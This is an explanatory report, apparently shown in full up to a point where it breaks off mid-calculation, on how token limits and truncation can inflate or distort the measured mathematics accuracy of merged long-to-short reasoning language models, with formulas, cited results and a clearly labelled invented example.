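# Do token limits inflate the measured accuracy of merged language models?

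## What are merged models, and how does a token limit enter their scores?

Model merging combines existing neural networks into a new one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a network turns input into output. The new network needs no further training. Since 2025, researchers have used merging to shorten the answers of reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. The merged models often write half as much or less, and in several published comparisons they also score higher on mathematics tests than the original reasoning model.

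Those tests cap the number of tokens in a response. A response that reaches the cap before giving an answer normally counts as wrong. Models that write shorter responses reach the cap less often, so they can score higher even if they are no better at mathematics.

### Tokens and long reasoning

Language models process and generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They generate one token at a time, each depending on everything before it, so longer responses take more computation and time.

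An ordinary language model answers a mathematics problem with a few lines of working. A reasoning model writes out a reasoning process of many steps, followed by a final answer (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Don't Overthink It*). Some steps contain words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark where the model checks a result or tries another route. *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 99% of responses from DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contained at least one phrase from a short list of such phrases. The share was close to zero for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model of the same size from Alibaba that answers briefly.

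Reasoning models write long responses because of how they are trained. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for responses that end in a correct answer. This reward does not penalize extra tokens, and checking its work sometimes lets the model correct a wrong answer. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that responses lengthened over the course of such training while performance improved. Smaller models can then learn to write long responses by training on text that a larger reasoning model wrote. DeepSeek-R1-7B was trained this way.

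The accuracy gained from longer responses depends on the problem. On the competition problems of MATH500, Wu and colleagues measured 52.2% for the brief Qwen model, which averaged 526 tokens per response, and 87.4% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B, which averaged 2,826. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the reasoning model wrote eight times as much as the brief one (1,062 tokens against 130) but scored only 89.3% against 88.9%. Researchers call wastefully long reasoning "overthinking". Yue and colleagues give the example of a model that produces a full chain of reasoning for "What is 2 + 3?".

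### Merging as arithmetic on weights

The simplest merge is a weighted average, or linear interpolation. Call the model that reasons at length the *long-reasoning parent*, with weights θ_long, and the model that answers briefly the *short-answer parent*, with weights θ_short. The *merged model* is

θ_merged = (1 − w) · θ_long + w · θ_short

where w, the *merge weight*, is the share given to the short-answer parent and runs from 0 to 1. The sum applies to every weight separately. If some connection has the value 0.80 in the long-reasoning parent and 0.50 in the short-answer parent, a merge weight of 0.3 gives 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71, and the same happens billions of times over.

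Many papers instead specify the long-reasoning parent's share. *Ada-R1* (2025), which starts further training from a merge, uses the same formula with α for this share, so w = 1 − α. Wu and colleagues also use α this way. As they raised it, accuracy and response length both increased, and a change of 0.1 moved the overall score by roughly half a point to a point. They usually kept α above 0.5. At α = 0.2, the merged model still scored more than 20 points higher than the short-answer parent, and its responses were at least a quarter longer.

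Much of the literature writes merges with *task vectors* instead. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose):

τ = θ_after − θ_before

Adding a scaled copy of τ to a model, θ_new = θ + λτ, moves that model towards the fine-tuned behaviour, and with λ = 1 the original model becomes the fine-tuned one exactly. For a pair of parents this is often the weighted average in other notation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning*, take the short-answer parent as the "before" model and the long-reasoning parent as the "after" model. Then

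θ_short + λ(θ_long − θ_short) = (1 − λ) · θ_short + λ · θ_long

and the merge weight is 1 − λ. (Yu and colleagues let λ vary from layer to layer, so each layer has its own merge weight.)

Two refinements of this arithmetic come up repeatedly in the results on reasoning models. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, which resets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, picks for every weight the direction (up or down) with the larger total movement across the models, and averages only the changes in that direction. Activation-based methods, such as the one in *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), run sample text through the models and use the resulting internal signals to set how strongly to merge each part of the network.

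Models can be merged only if they have the same architecture, since otherwise their weights do not correspond one to one. In practice, they also need a common ancestor, for reasons Crisostomi (2026) explains in a doctoral thesis, *Model Merging*. Reordering the neurons in a layer, with matching changes in the next layer, does not change a network's behaviour, so networks that compute the same function can have their neurons in different orders. Two networks trained separately from scratch will generally end up with different orders, and averaging them mixes unrelated quantities and destroys what both had learned. Models fine-tuned from one pre-trained ancestor mostly keep its neuron order. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) relied on this in *Model soups* when they averaged many fine-tuned versions of one image model. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single version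 and took no more computation to run.

Merging can fail even when the models share a base model. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B are both reasoning models descended from Qwen2.5-32B, and each scores about 96% on GSM8K. When Wu and colleagues averaged the two models' weights, the merged model scored 47.7%. They suspect that the different training methods, reinforcement learning for QwQ and direct fine-tuning for the DeepSeek model, moved the weights too far apart. Including Qwen2.5-32B in the average raised the score to 94.9%.

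### Long-to-short merging

*Long-to-short* merging combines a long-reasoning parent with a short-answer parent to keep the accuracy of the first while bringing the computation needed per answer closer to that of the second. A user can also shorten responses by asking for brevity in the prompt, though Wu and colleagues describe the results as unstable across models and prompts. A developer can train the model to be brief, but this takes computation and usually requires examples of good short answers. Merging needs only the two parents' weights, which anyone can download for many open models.

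The Kimi team tried it early, taking a plain average of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model with the stated aim of improving performance under a limited token budget. In March 2025, Wu and colleagues compared many merging methods on Qwen models of four sizes. At the 7-billion-weight size, their TIES merge averaged 54.8% over six benchmarks, against 54.5% for the long-reasoning parent, with responses 53% shorter. Yao and colleagues reported that their own method, applied to the same two parents, scored 55.8% and shortened responses by 55.3%. Reported savings have since grown. For models of 1.5 billion weights, *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an average response of 411 tokens, compared with 5,671 for the long-reasoning parent.

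Merging has made responses both shorter and more accurate mainly in small models. At 14 billion weights, Wu and colleagues found that a plain average lengthened responses by 14.7%, and the one method that improved accuracy on all three benchmarks they ran at that size also made responses longer.

### How one problem gets its mark

Each of these accuracies is the share of problems that a program marked correct. For example, a problem might ask how many minutes a tank holding 240 litres takes to empty if it drains at 15 litres a minute. The reference answer would be 16.

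The test program first builds a prompt from the problem and an instruction about the form of the answer, typically to put the final result in a marked box so that software can find it. Some prompts also include a few solved examples. Wu and colleagues gave examples to the short-answer models but, following DeepSeek's recommendation, not to the reasoning models.

The model then generates its response token by token until it either produces a special end token, which means that it has finished, or reaches the *token limit*, B, the most tokens the tester allows for one response. In the second case the software stops generation, which is called *truncation*, and the share of responses that end this way is the *truncation rate*. The Kimi team's training records label the two endings "normal stop" and "cut by length". The prompt usually doesn't mention the limit, so the model has no basis for shortening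 its response as it nears the limit.

Next, the program searches the text for the final answer. In a finished response, it finds the box and extracts "16". A truncated response usually has no box yet, so it is normally marked wrong. It can still be marked correct if the model boxed a correct provisional answer before it went on checking, or if the program is one of those that fall back on the last number in the text and that number happens to be right.

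Last, the program compares the extracted answer with the reference answer. It has to treat equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as the same. It records a one for a match and a zero otherwise.

Suppose a reasoning model works out 240 ÷ 15 = 16 by its 300th token, spends another 850 tokens checking whether the rate is constant and redoing the division, and writes its boxed answer at token 1,200. The item scores one under a 2,000-token limit but zero under a 1,000-token limit, because the output is cut off before the boxed answer, even though the model had already calculated the right number. A merged model that divides, boxes the result and stops at token 350 scores one under both limits.

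The limit acts only during generation, but in the mark its effect is indistinguishable from a mathematical mistake. The share of correct marks is therefore always an accuracy under a given limit, which this report calls *measured accuracy* and writes A(B). *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Zhu and Li (2025), lists a closely related metric called HCA(k), the fraction of outputs that are correct and no longer than k. Researchers choose k to reward brevity. An ordinary benchmark score contains the same kind of cutoff, but readers tend to take the score as a measure of ability alone.

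Wu and colleagues set the maximum length at 8K tokens for short-answer models and 10K for reasoning models, and Yao and colleagues used the same values. Both groups report accuracy and average response length for each benchmark, but neither figure gives the truncation rate.

### The six benchmarks

Most of the long-to-short results come from the same six sets of mathematics problems, which Yu and colleagues were still using in November 2026. The table gives the size of each set and the average response lengths that Wu and colleagues measured for the two 7-billion-weight parent models.

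| Benchmark | Content | Problems | One problem is worth | Short-answer parent, tokens | Long-reasoning parent, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 1,319 | 0.08 points | 130 | 1,062 |
| MATH500 | Competition problems at graded levels of difficulty | 500 | 0.2 points | 526 | 2,826 |
| Minerva Math | Undergraduate science and mathematics | 272 | 0.4 points | 957 | 3,056 |
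| OlympiadBench | Olympiad problems | 675 | 0.15 points | 1,259 | 5,794 |
| College Math | University textbook problems | 2,818 | 0.04 points | 795 | 2,462 |
| AIME24 | The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination | 30 | 3.3 points | 1,528 | 8,675 |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points. The average reported in these papers is usually the plain mean of the six benchmark percentages, so AIME24 makes up a sixth of it despite containing only about one in 190 of the problems. One AIME24 problem moves that average by almost 0.6 points, about twice the margin by which Wu and colleagues' TIES merge beat its long-reasoning parent. AIME24 also has the longest responses, so a token limit is most likely to matter there.

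On AIME24, that merge solved ten problems (33.3%) and its long-reasoning parent solved seven (23.3%). The merged model averaged 3,302 tokens per response. The parent averaged 8,675, with a maximum of about 10,000. The merged model could have solved three more problems because merging made it better at math, or because the parent ran out of tokens before it finished. Whenever a merged model scores higher and writes less, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better problem-solving and how much from finishing within the token limit.

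## How can shorter answers raise a score without better problem-solving?

Without a token limit, a response ends after some number of tokens L, and its final answer is right or wrong. Under a limit of B tokens, that answer normally counts only if L is at most B.

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) classify responses under a token limit as finished and correct, finished and wrong, or unfinished. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. One response gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing small primes when it hit the limit, so nobody knows what it would have answered.

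Measured accuracy is therefore the probability of two things happening together:

A(B) = P(the answer is correct and L ≤ B)

The probability is taken over the problems in the benchmark and, if the model picks its tokens partly at random, over its possible responses to each one. The formula assumes that an unfinished response scores zero and that the limit affects only where the text stops. The second assumption fails if the prompt states the limit. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (2026) reports that putting a budget in the instructions changed the answer itself as well as the stopping point.

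Raising B can only add correct answers, so A(B) climbs and then levels off. The level it reaches is the *plateau accuracy*, A(∞). The gap between the plateau and the measured score is the *truncation loss*, the correct answers that the limit removes:

T(B) = A(∞) − A(B) = P(the answer is correct and B < L < ∞)

The accuracy lost to truncation can't exceed the share of responses that were truncated, and it equals that share only if every truncated response would have been correct. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of reasoning about preferences, gives a worst-case estimate. Of 8,640 responses, 185 were unfinished, and counting them all as correct raises accuracy from 83.46% to 85.60%, so the loss is at most 2.1 points.

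A token limit often lowers accuracy by much less than the share of responses it cuts off, because long responses are less likely to be right. Jiang and colleagues estimated the rate at which unfinished responses reach a correct answer as they grow longer, for ten model configurations on competition problems. In all ten, the rate rose early and then declined. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports an extreme case for Nemotron-4B, a small Nvidia model, on hard problems. Its responses either ended within 2,000 tokens, with 88% correct, or ran for 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, with 0.6% correct. A limit of 10,000 tokens would cut off all the long responses but barely lower accuracy.

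A token limit also affects some models more than others. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the weaker configurations generally wrote shorter responses and failed by finishing with a wrong answer. The stronger ones mostly wrote longer responses and more often failed by running out of tokens, although the most accurate model wrote short responses. If the two parents of a merge differ in this way, the same limit lowers the score of the long-reasoning parent more.

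### The measured gain over the parent

Writing A(B) as A(∞) − T(B) for both models and subtracting gives the gain of a merged model over its long-reasoning parent:

A_merged(B) − A_parent(B) = [A_merged(∞) − A_parent(∞)] + T_parent(B) − T_merged(B)

The left side is the gain a paper reports. The bracket is the change in accuracy when both models have all the tokens they need. The last two terms are the correct answers that each model loses to the limit. A briefer merged model usually loses fewer, and the difference adds to its reported gain. Yu and colleagues report an accuracy gain of over 4% alongside responses up to 93.1% shorter, but we can't tell from that total alone how much each term contributed.

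The equation is an identity, so it doesn't imply that truncation explains any particular result. Truncation can also work against a merged model. If a merge lengthens responses, as a plain average of 14-billion-weight models did for Wu and colleagues, the token limit may cut off more of its answers than its parent's, and its score then understates what it can do.

Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, provides real numbers for every term, though for a fine-tuned model and not a merge. Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B mainly on its own shortest correct responses and compared the resulting model, Concise-9B, with the original on 1,276 hard problems. With a limit of 32K tokens of reasoning, Concise-9B solved 4 fewer problems. Lorup then let every unfinished response continue to 80K tokens. The original model gained 32 problems and Concise-9B gained 11, which left Concise-9B 25 behind:

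−4 = −25 + 32 − 11

At 8K tokens, Concise-9B was 27 problems ahead. Since it was 25 behind at 80K, the other model must have lost 52 more problems to truncation than Concise-9B did at 8K, compared with 21 more at 32K. A reader who saw only the 8K result would conclude that training for brevity had improved the model, while one who saw only the 80K result would conclude that it had made the model worse. Both 95% intervals barely exclude zero, at +1 to +53 problems for the 8K difference and −49 to −1 for the 80K difference.

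One tempting way around the problem is to compare accuracy among finished responses only. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, split a score in this way:

A(B) = (share of responses that finish) × (accuracy among those that finish)

This split is exact and helps diagnose why a model scores badly. On the CogniLoad logic benchmark, Kaiser and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was usually right when it finished but often ran out of tokens. Accuracy among finished responses is still not plateau accuracy, because the limit determines which responses are included. Responses to easy problems tend to finish first, so when a model starts to finish harder problems, its accuracy among finished responses can fall even as it solves more problems overall.

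In *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, Mia and Amini (2026) edited one set of numbers in the weights of Qwen3.5 models so that the layers that carry a running memory of the text forget faster. The edit, which required no training, shortened reasoning on MATH500 by 12 to 19%. Under a limit of 34,000 tokens, the accuracy of the 2-billion-weight model rose by 10 points, a net gain of 50 problems. The original model had left 161 problems unfinished. The edited model finished 79 of them, and these produced most of the gain. Accuracy among finished responses fell from 97.6% to 94.1%. Neither change in accuracy measures a change in problem-solving. When Mia and Amini raised the limit to 81,920 tokens, the edited model's responses were still shorter, but they detected no change in accuracy.

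### An invented example with five merge weights

Suppose a researcher tests a parent model that reasons at length and four merges of it under the same token limit. The figures below are invented. The first row shows the unmerged parent.

| Merge weight | Plateau accuracy | Truncation loss | Measured accuracy | Measured gain over parent | Plateau change from parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parent) | 60 | 15 | 45 | – | – |
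| 0.2 | 60 | 11 | 49 | +4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 57 | 6 | 51 | +6 | −3 |
| 0.6 | 52 | 2 | 50 | +5 | −8 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 0 | 40 | −5 | −20 |

The researcher sees only the measured columns, picks the merge at 0.4 and reports a gain of 6 points, but its plateau accuracy is 3 points below the parent's. The token limit lowers the parent's score by 15 points and the merge's by only 6, so the measured difference is −3 + 15 − 6 = +6.

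The limit has misled the researcher in two ways. One is an unfair comparison, or *comparison effect*. The parent scores 45 although it could reach 60, so any merge that loses less to the limit looks better against the parent than it should. The merge at 0.6 appears to beat the parent by 5 points even though its plateau is 8 points lower.

The other is a *selection effect*, in which the limit changes which merge scores highest. On plateau accuracy, the best merge is at 0.2, which matches its parent. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers plateau accuracy by 3 points but reduces truncation loss by 5, so the measured score rises by 2. Going on to 0.6 lowers plateau accuracy by another 5 points and reduces truncation loss by only 4, so the score falls by 1. Ranking by measured accuracy favours a larger share of the short-answer parent as long as each increase reduces truncation loss by more than it lowers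 plateau accuracy.

The comparison effect can occur alone. If every merge in the table lost 5 points to the limit, the four would score 55, 52, 47 and 35. The researcher would correctly pick 0.2 but would report a 10-point gain over the parent when the true gain is zero.

Testing the parent more fairly may not remove the selection effect. Suppose the researcher tests the parent under a generous limit, where it scores 60, but still ranks the merges under the tight limit. The merge at 0.4 again ranks first, with 51, and now looks 9 points worse than the parent when it is really 3 points worse. Retesting this merge under the generous limit corrects the comparison to 57 against 60, but the researcher has already discarded the better merge at 0.2.

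To avoid the selection effect, the researcher needs to rank the merges under a limit where their truncation losses are small, or at least similar. If a higher limit halved every loss in the table, the scores would be 52.5, 54.5, 54, 51 and 40, and the merge at 0.2 would score highest. It would still show a 2-point gain that comes entirely from truncation.

Someone who will run the model under the original limit can still reasonably choose 0.4, since it gives them 51 correct answers per hundred problems instead of 45. But the 6-point gain doesn't mean the model is better at mathematics.

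### What an average length can rule out

The average response lengths that merging papers publish don't reveal the truncation rate, but they do put a ceiling on it. Every response that hits the limit contributes B tokens to the total, and every other response contributes at least zero. If a share ρ of responses hits the limit, the average is at least ρB, and therefore

truncation loss ≤ truncation rate ≤ average length ÷ B

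If responses average 2,000 tokens under a limit of 10,000, at most 20% of them can hit the limit, by Markov's inequality. The rate could reach 20% only if all the other responses were empty.

The ceiling can sometimes show that part of a gain is real. Since the merged model's truncation loss can't be negative, the decomposition gives

plateau gain ≥ measured gain − (parent's average length ÷ B)

If a parent averages 200 tokens under a limit of 10,000, truncation can explain at most 2 points of the merged model's gain, so at least 3 points of a measured 5-point gain are plateau gain. Long-reasoning parents write far more. Wu and colleagues' parent averaged 8,675 tokens on AIME24 with a limit of about 10,000, so truncation could explain up to about 87 points. That bound is too high to show how much of the merged model's ten-point lead came from truncation.

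A few papers report both averages and truncation rates, so readers can compare the ceiling with the true figure. The table's three coding results come from *SEER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and its mathematics result comes from *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026).

| Model and test | Token limit | Average length | Ceiling on truncation rate | Actual truncation rate |
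|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HumanEval (coding) | 16,384 | 3,701 | 22.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP (coding) | 16,384 | 3,712 | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, LiveCodeBench (coding) | 16,384 | 10,500 | 64.1% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-4B, mathematics | 2,048 | 2,018 | 98.5% | 93.3% |

The ceiling is close to the true value when most responses reach the token limit, and well above it when few do. Qwen3-8B's responses have almost the same average length on HumanEval and MBPP, but its truncation rate is nearly twice as high on MBPP.

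An average length below the limit B gives no useful *lower* bound on the share of responses that hit the limit, because that share could be zero. For example, an average of 4,000 tokens under a limit of 10,000 could come from a thousand responses of 4,000 tokens each, or from 375 that hit the limit and 625 of 400 tokens each. The second pattern is more realistic for hard problems if responses split into short successes and very long failures, as Nemotron-4B's did. Hardly any responses are then close to the average length. A published maximum length would be more informative, because a maximum below B shows that no response hit the limit.

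Even an accurate truncation rate is a poor measure of how many correct answers are missing. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) collected 15,000 responses to MATH500 problems from a 9-billion-parameter Nvidia model with a limit of 65,536 tokens, then rescored them as if the limit had been 8,192. The average length under the lower limit works out at about 2,700 tokens, so truncation could have lowered the score by up to 33 points. The actual loss was between 4 and 5 points. Much of the extra length was in wrong answers, which had a median of 9,924 tokens, compared with 1,833 for correct ones.

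### Responses that never end

Reasoning models sometimes get stuck repeating the same passage until the software stops them. If a response would repeat forever, L is infinite and no limit would let it finish, so it never counts towards plateau accuracy or truncation loss. If merging turns such a response into a finished, correct one, the gain is in *plateau* accuracy. If the merged model instead finishes with a wrong answer, accuracy doesn't change.

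In some tests, most of the unfinished responses are stuck in loops. In Huang and colleagues' coding tests, 3,298 responses hit the limit, and 2,848 of them (86.4%) repeated the same long string at least 20 times. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, only 31 of 45,000 responses from three models reached 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those ended in exact repetition. A higher limit may therefore do little to help a long-reasoning parent, even if many of its responses are truncated.

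Whether a loop is endless depends on how the software chooses each token. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, showed that under plain random sampling every token keeps some chance of selection, so the model can always leave the loop. Many systems instead use *top-p* sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%. If the loop's next token alone has a probability of at least 90%, it is the only candidate and the loop must continue. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can also trap a model in a loop.

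Under top-p sampling at 90%, 71 to 100% of the repeated passages in Chen and Wang's tests had no possible exit at any point in their last ten repetitions. Under plain sampling, none were locked in this way, but a very unlikely exit may take longer to occur than any practical token limit allows. The same stuck response can therefore count as endless under one sampling setting and as very long under another.

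There is a good argument for counting an end to looping as real improvement. Extra tokens would not have helped the looping parent, and its user would never have received an answer. Looping also seems to reflect something the model has failed to learn. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on AIME problems with little or no randomness. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on text from QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. In one case, they took the small model's response from just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it. The larger model made substantial progress without getting stuck.

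The counterargument is that a tester can often remove loops without changing the model. Pipis and colleagues found that looping largely disappeared as they raised the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and most developers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid it. A parent model tested with greedy decoding may score lower than its merged model because of that setting, much as it might because of a tight token limit.

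It is probably fairest to count a merged model's improvement from no longer looping as a plateau gain only if the parent model still loops at its recommended settings, and to report it separately from other gains. A model that stops repeating itself can become more reliable without getting any better at mathematics.

Some testers set a token limit to catch loops. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), a study of whether separate copies of a model can coordinate, used a limit of 2,500 tokens because longer outputs in preliminary trials were consistently loops, and it scored unfinished trials as failures. That is reasonable if the pattern holds for every model tested, but the study tried no other limit, so its results don't show how many genuine attempts were cut off.

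No test with a finite token limit can always distinguish an endless loop from a very long response that would eventually finish. Across all the problem sets, 544 of the original model's responses hit Lorup's 32K limit, and 21 of those were still unfinished at 80K. Any published plateau accuracy is therefore an estimate based on the highest limit tested.

### Forced answers and partial credit

Unfinished responses can still score if the marking program accepts a number from the text, or if the software closes the model's reasoning at the limit and prompts it for an answer immediately. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, add a second term for such cases:

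A(B) = F(B) · a_finished + [1 − F(B)] · a_cut

Here F(B) is the share of responses that finish within the limit, a_finished is their accuracy, and a_cut is the accuracy credited to the rest. The formula used so far is the case where a_cut is zero.

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens and a marking program that searched unfinished text for an answer. The 37.4% of responses that finished were 99.0% correct, and the remaining 62.6% still earned 31.8%:

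0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9

The same outputs would have scored 37.0% without credit for unfinished responses. Two papers that test the same model under the same limit could report scores 20 points apart just because they mark unfinished responses differently.

With such credit, truncation loss is the truncation rate times the gap between the accuracy the unfinished responses would eventually have reached and the accuracy they were credited with. The decomposition and the ceiling from average length still hold, but A(B) can now fall as the limit rises. For example, a model may have a correct provisional answer at token 5,000 and replace it with a wrong one by token 9,000. The lower limit then gives the higher score, and the truncation loss for that response is negative.

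Forcing an answer reduces the comparison effect but doesn't remove it. Lorup's test forced an answer from every response that hit the limit, and the original model still solved 32 more problems when those responses were allowed to continue. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compared several methods of answering from unfinished reasoning. Their scores converged at higher limits mainly because fewer responses were cut off, rather than because the methods had become equally good at using partial work. Lorup also found that responses that end naturally are right more often than responses of the same length that are forced to answer. A model that writes shorter responses therefore keeps some advantage near the limit even when every response gets an answer.

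## How far can the token limit alone move a model's score?

In a *limit sweep*, a tester runs one model on the same problems under several token limits. The prompts and marking rules stay the same, so any large change in the score comes from the limit.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B at seven token limits on all 1,319 GSM8K problems. The model used greedy decoding, with its long reasoning mode switched off.

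| Token limit | Measured accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

At 8 tokens, the model solved one problem. At 1,024, it solved 1,229.

Almost the whole rise came between 128 and 512 tokens. Raising a limit from B₁ to B₂ adds the correct responses whose lengths fall between the two:

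A(B₂) − A(B₁) = P(the answer is correct and B₁ < L ≤ B₂)

Testing a model at several token limits shows how the lengths of its correct responses are distributed. Few of Qwen3-8B's correct responses needed more than 512 tokens, so halving the limit from 1,024 to 512 lowered its score by about one point. Halving it again to 256 lowered the score by 40 points, because 256 tokens is in the middle of the distribution.

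At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% were scored as correct. At least a tenth of the responses were therefore cut off but still scored as correct. In a related test, Verma saw some responses continue after giving a marked answer, which would explain this.

A rise in the overall score can hide problems that a model gets wrong only when the limit is higher, so Verma also compared results problem by problem. On a subset of 512 problems, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens changed 197 marks from wrong to correct and none from correct to wrong. On the full set, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left 99.47% of final answers the same. Of the seven that changed, only one changed its mark, from correct to wrong.

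Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, report far more losses. They ran four models at seven limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens on GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In 1,193 cases, a model solved a problem at one limit and failed it at a higher one, although it finished its response both times. They attribute these cases to overthinking, but variation between runs seems a likelier cause. Their prompts didn't mention the limit, so under greedy decoding a response that ends after 200 tokens should be the same whether the limit is 512 or 4,096. Nearly half of the cases came from one small Llama model on GSM8K. The researchers accessed that model through three providers, and Verma found that even greedy decoding doesn't always reproduce the same text.

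### Finding the plateau in practice

Verma ran a second sweep that included higher limits to find the plateau, and measured accuracy of 93.25% at both 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096. Quadrupling the limit lengthened the average response only from 290 to 293 tokens, since nearly all responses were already ending on their own. For this model and test, the plateau starts between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

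A score has plateaued only if it stays flat as the limit rises and the truncation rate is close to zero. Scores can also be nearly flat when the limit is too low. Verma's rose by only two points between 8 and 64 tokens, because hardly any response had reached its answer. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, counts a rerun as adequate when the limit cuts off at most 1% of responses. Its original limit of 320 tokens had cut off 29.8% of GSM8K responses from one Qwen model and 40.7% from a smaller one.

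Truncating more outputs does not always lower a model's score. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a limit of 40 tokens cut off 248 of 348 outputs from Google's Gemma 4 26B and a limit of 256 cut off 60, but the number of correct outputs was 84 at both limits.

The plateau also depends on the test set-up. Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the same GSM8K problems, also with greedy decoding and long reasoning switched off. The model's responses averaged about 150 tokens, roughly half as long as in Verma's test, and with a 256-token limit it scored 87.5%, compared with 51.55% in Verma's. With long reasoning switched on, it scored 18.0% at the same limit in Nie and colleagues' test and 8.4% in Verma's, where every response hit the limit.

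### Why the same limit can be harmless on one test and severe on another

Harder problems usually take more steps, so responses to them tend to be longer. Nie and colleagues measured the difference for an 8-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, the software had to force an answer in 1.4% of the model's responses on GSM8K and 65% on the harder MATH500. Its MATH500 accuracy rose from 28.4% at 1,024 tokens to 40.2% at 2,048 and 49.0% at 4,096. At the highest limit, 22.4% of responses still needed a forced answer, so accuracy may rise further with a higher limit.

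The same pattern appears within a single benchmark. MATH500 problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5, and Nie and colleagues scored Qwen3-8B on each level with long reasoning switched on.

| Difficulty | Problems | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 43 | 11.6% | 44.2% | 81.4% |
| Level 2 | 90 | 8.9% | 31.1% | 60.0% |
| Level 3 | 105 | 8.6% | 21.0% | 50.5% |
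| Level 4 | 128 | 4.7% | 9.4% | 38.3% |
| Level 5 | 134 | 2.2% | 6.7% | 21.6% |

At 2,048 tokens, the model could show most of its ability on the easiest problems but not on the hardest. The level 5 score also includes failures that the token limit didn't cause, and we can't tell how many without testing a higher limit. The figures are also fairly rough. They combine to 44.0% at 2,048 tokens, while another run by Nie and colleagues, with a different random seed and different hardware, scored 54.8%.

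Even a generous limit can cut off responses on hard tests. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used a limit of 32,768 tokens, which cut off less than 1% of MATH500 responses from each of eight models. On AIME problems, the same limit cut off 6.8 to 11.4% of responses from the four reasoning models. A newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows a similar difference between subjects. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* reports that 94% of its responses to medical exam questions reached a valid answer within 1,500 tokens, but only 59% did on GPQA-Diamond.

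Truncation greatly lowers a model's score on a hard test only if the model could solve many more of the problems with more tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason at length, solved three or four of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at 2,048 tokens and five at 16,000, in runs that *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports.

A token limit can sharply lower scores even on an easy test. When Nie and colleagues tested models on GSM8K with long reasoning on and a 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9%, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B scored only 18.4% and finished 0.7% of its responses. At 4,096 tokens, the larger model scored 87.5%, still well below the 98.0% it reached with long reasoning off. Nie and colleagues attribute the greater loss to model size, but the two models also come from different generations, and a 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model scored a similar 15.5% at 512 tokens.

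Parent models are also sensitive to the limit. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested three small reasoning models at different output limits, including the DeepSeek-R1-7B that Wu and colleagues used as their long-reasoning parent. All three models' scores depended heavily on the limit, especially on problems that call for long responses.

### How marking changes the effect

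Suppose a tester leaves long responses out instead of marking them wrong. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) tried this on AIME 2024, where 73.2% of all responses were correct. Dropping every response over 12,000 words removed 29.9% of them and raised accuracy among the rest to 80.6%. If the dropped responses had counted as wrong, accuracy would have been

0.701 × 80.6 = 56.5%

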